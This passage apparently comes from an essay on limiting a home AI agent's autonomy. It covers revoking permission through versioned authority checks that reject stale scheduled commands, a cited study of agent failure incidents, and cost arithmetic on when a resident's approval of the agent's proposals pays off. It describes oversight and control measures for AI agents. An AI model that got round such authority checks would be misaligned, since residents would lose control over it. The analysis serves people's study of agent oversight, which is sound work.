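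Withdrawing permission also has to stop actions that the agent has already scheduled. Suppose the agent schedules a lower temperature for midnight, and at six a resident withdraws its permission to lower the heating. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* handles this by numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again just before an action takes effect. The midnight command carries an old number, so the thermostat rejects it. So far, the method has been tested only in simulated financial trading.

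Reducing autonomy doesn't make the agent more accurate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both autonomy levels it compared. The level affected how far the failure reached and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that goes back to proposing actions may still mistake a stranger for the carer, and the resident still has to notice the error.

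### When the agent makes fewer mistakes than people

The strongest reason to relax the limits is that people make mistakes too. Suppose residents who answer the door themselves let in the wrong person once in 1,000 times. Each visit then costs 50 cents in expected losses and 10 cents' worth of attention. An agent acting alone would be better if it were wrong less than once in about 830 unlockings. Showing that takes 2,500 faultless unlockings instead of 15,000, or about eight months at ten a day.

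However, the household can benefit from having a resident check the agent's proposals even if the agent is better than the resident. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 times and the resident catches half of the errors, each visit costs 35 cents, compared with 50 cents for the agent alone and 60 cents for the resident alone.

That changes as the agent improves. At one error in 4,000, letting it act alone costs 12.5 cents a visit, compared with about 16 cents with the same check. Keeping the approval step would then waste money and attention, and sometimes leave a carer waiting outside. The objection to permanent caution is therefore sound, but the household would need about 12,000 faultless unlockings to show that the agent is this reliable. Even those wouldn't show how it responds to a determined burglar. A maker could supply better evidence by pooling records for one version of the software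 and paying independent testers to attack it. The owner could then decide to raise the limit on the agent's autonomy.
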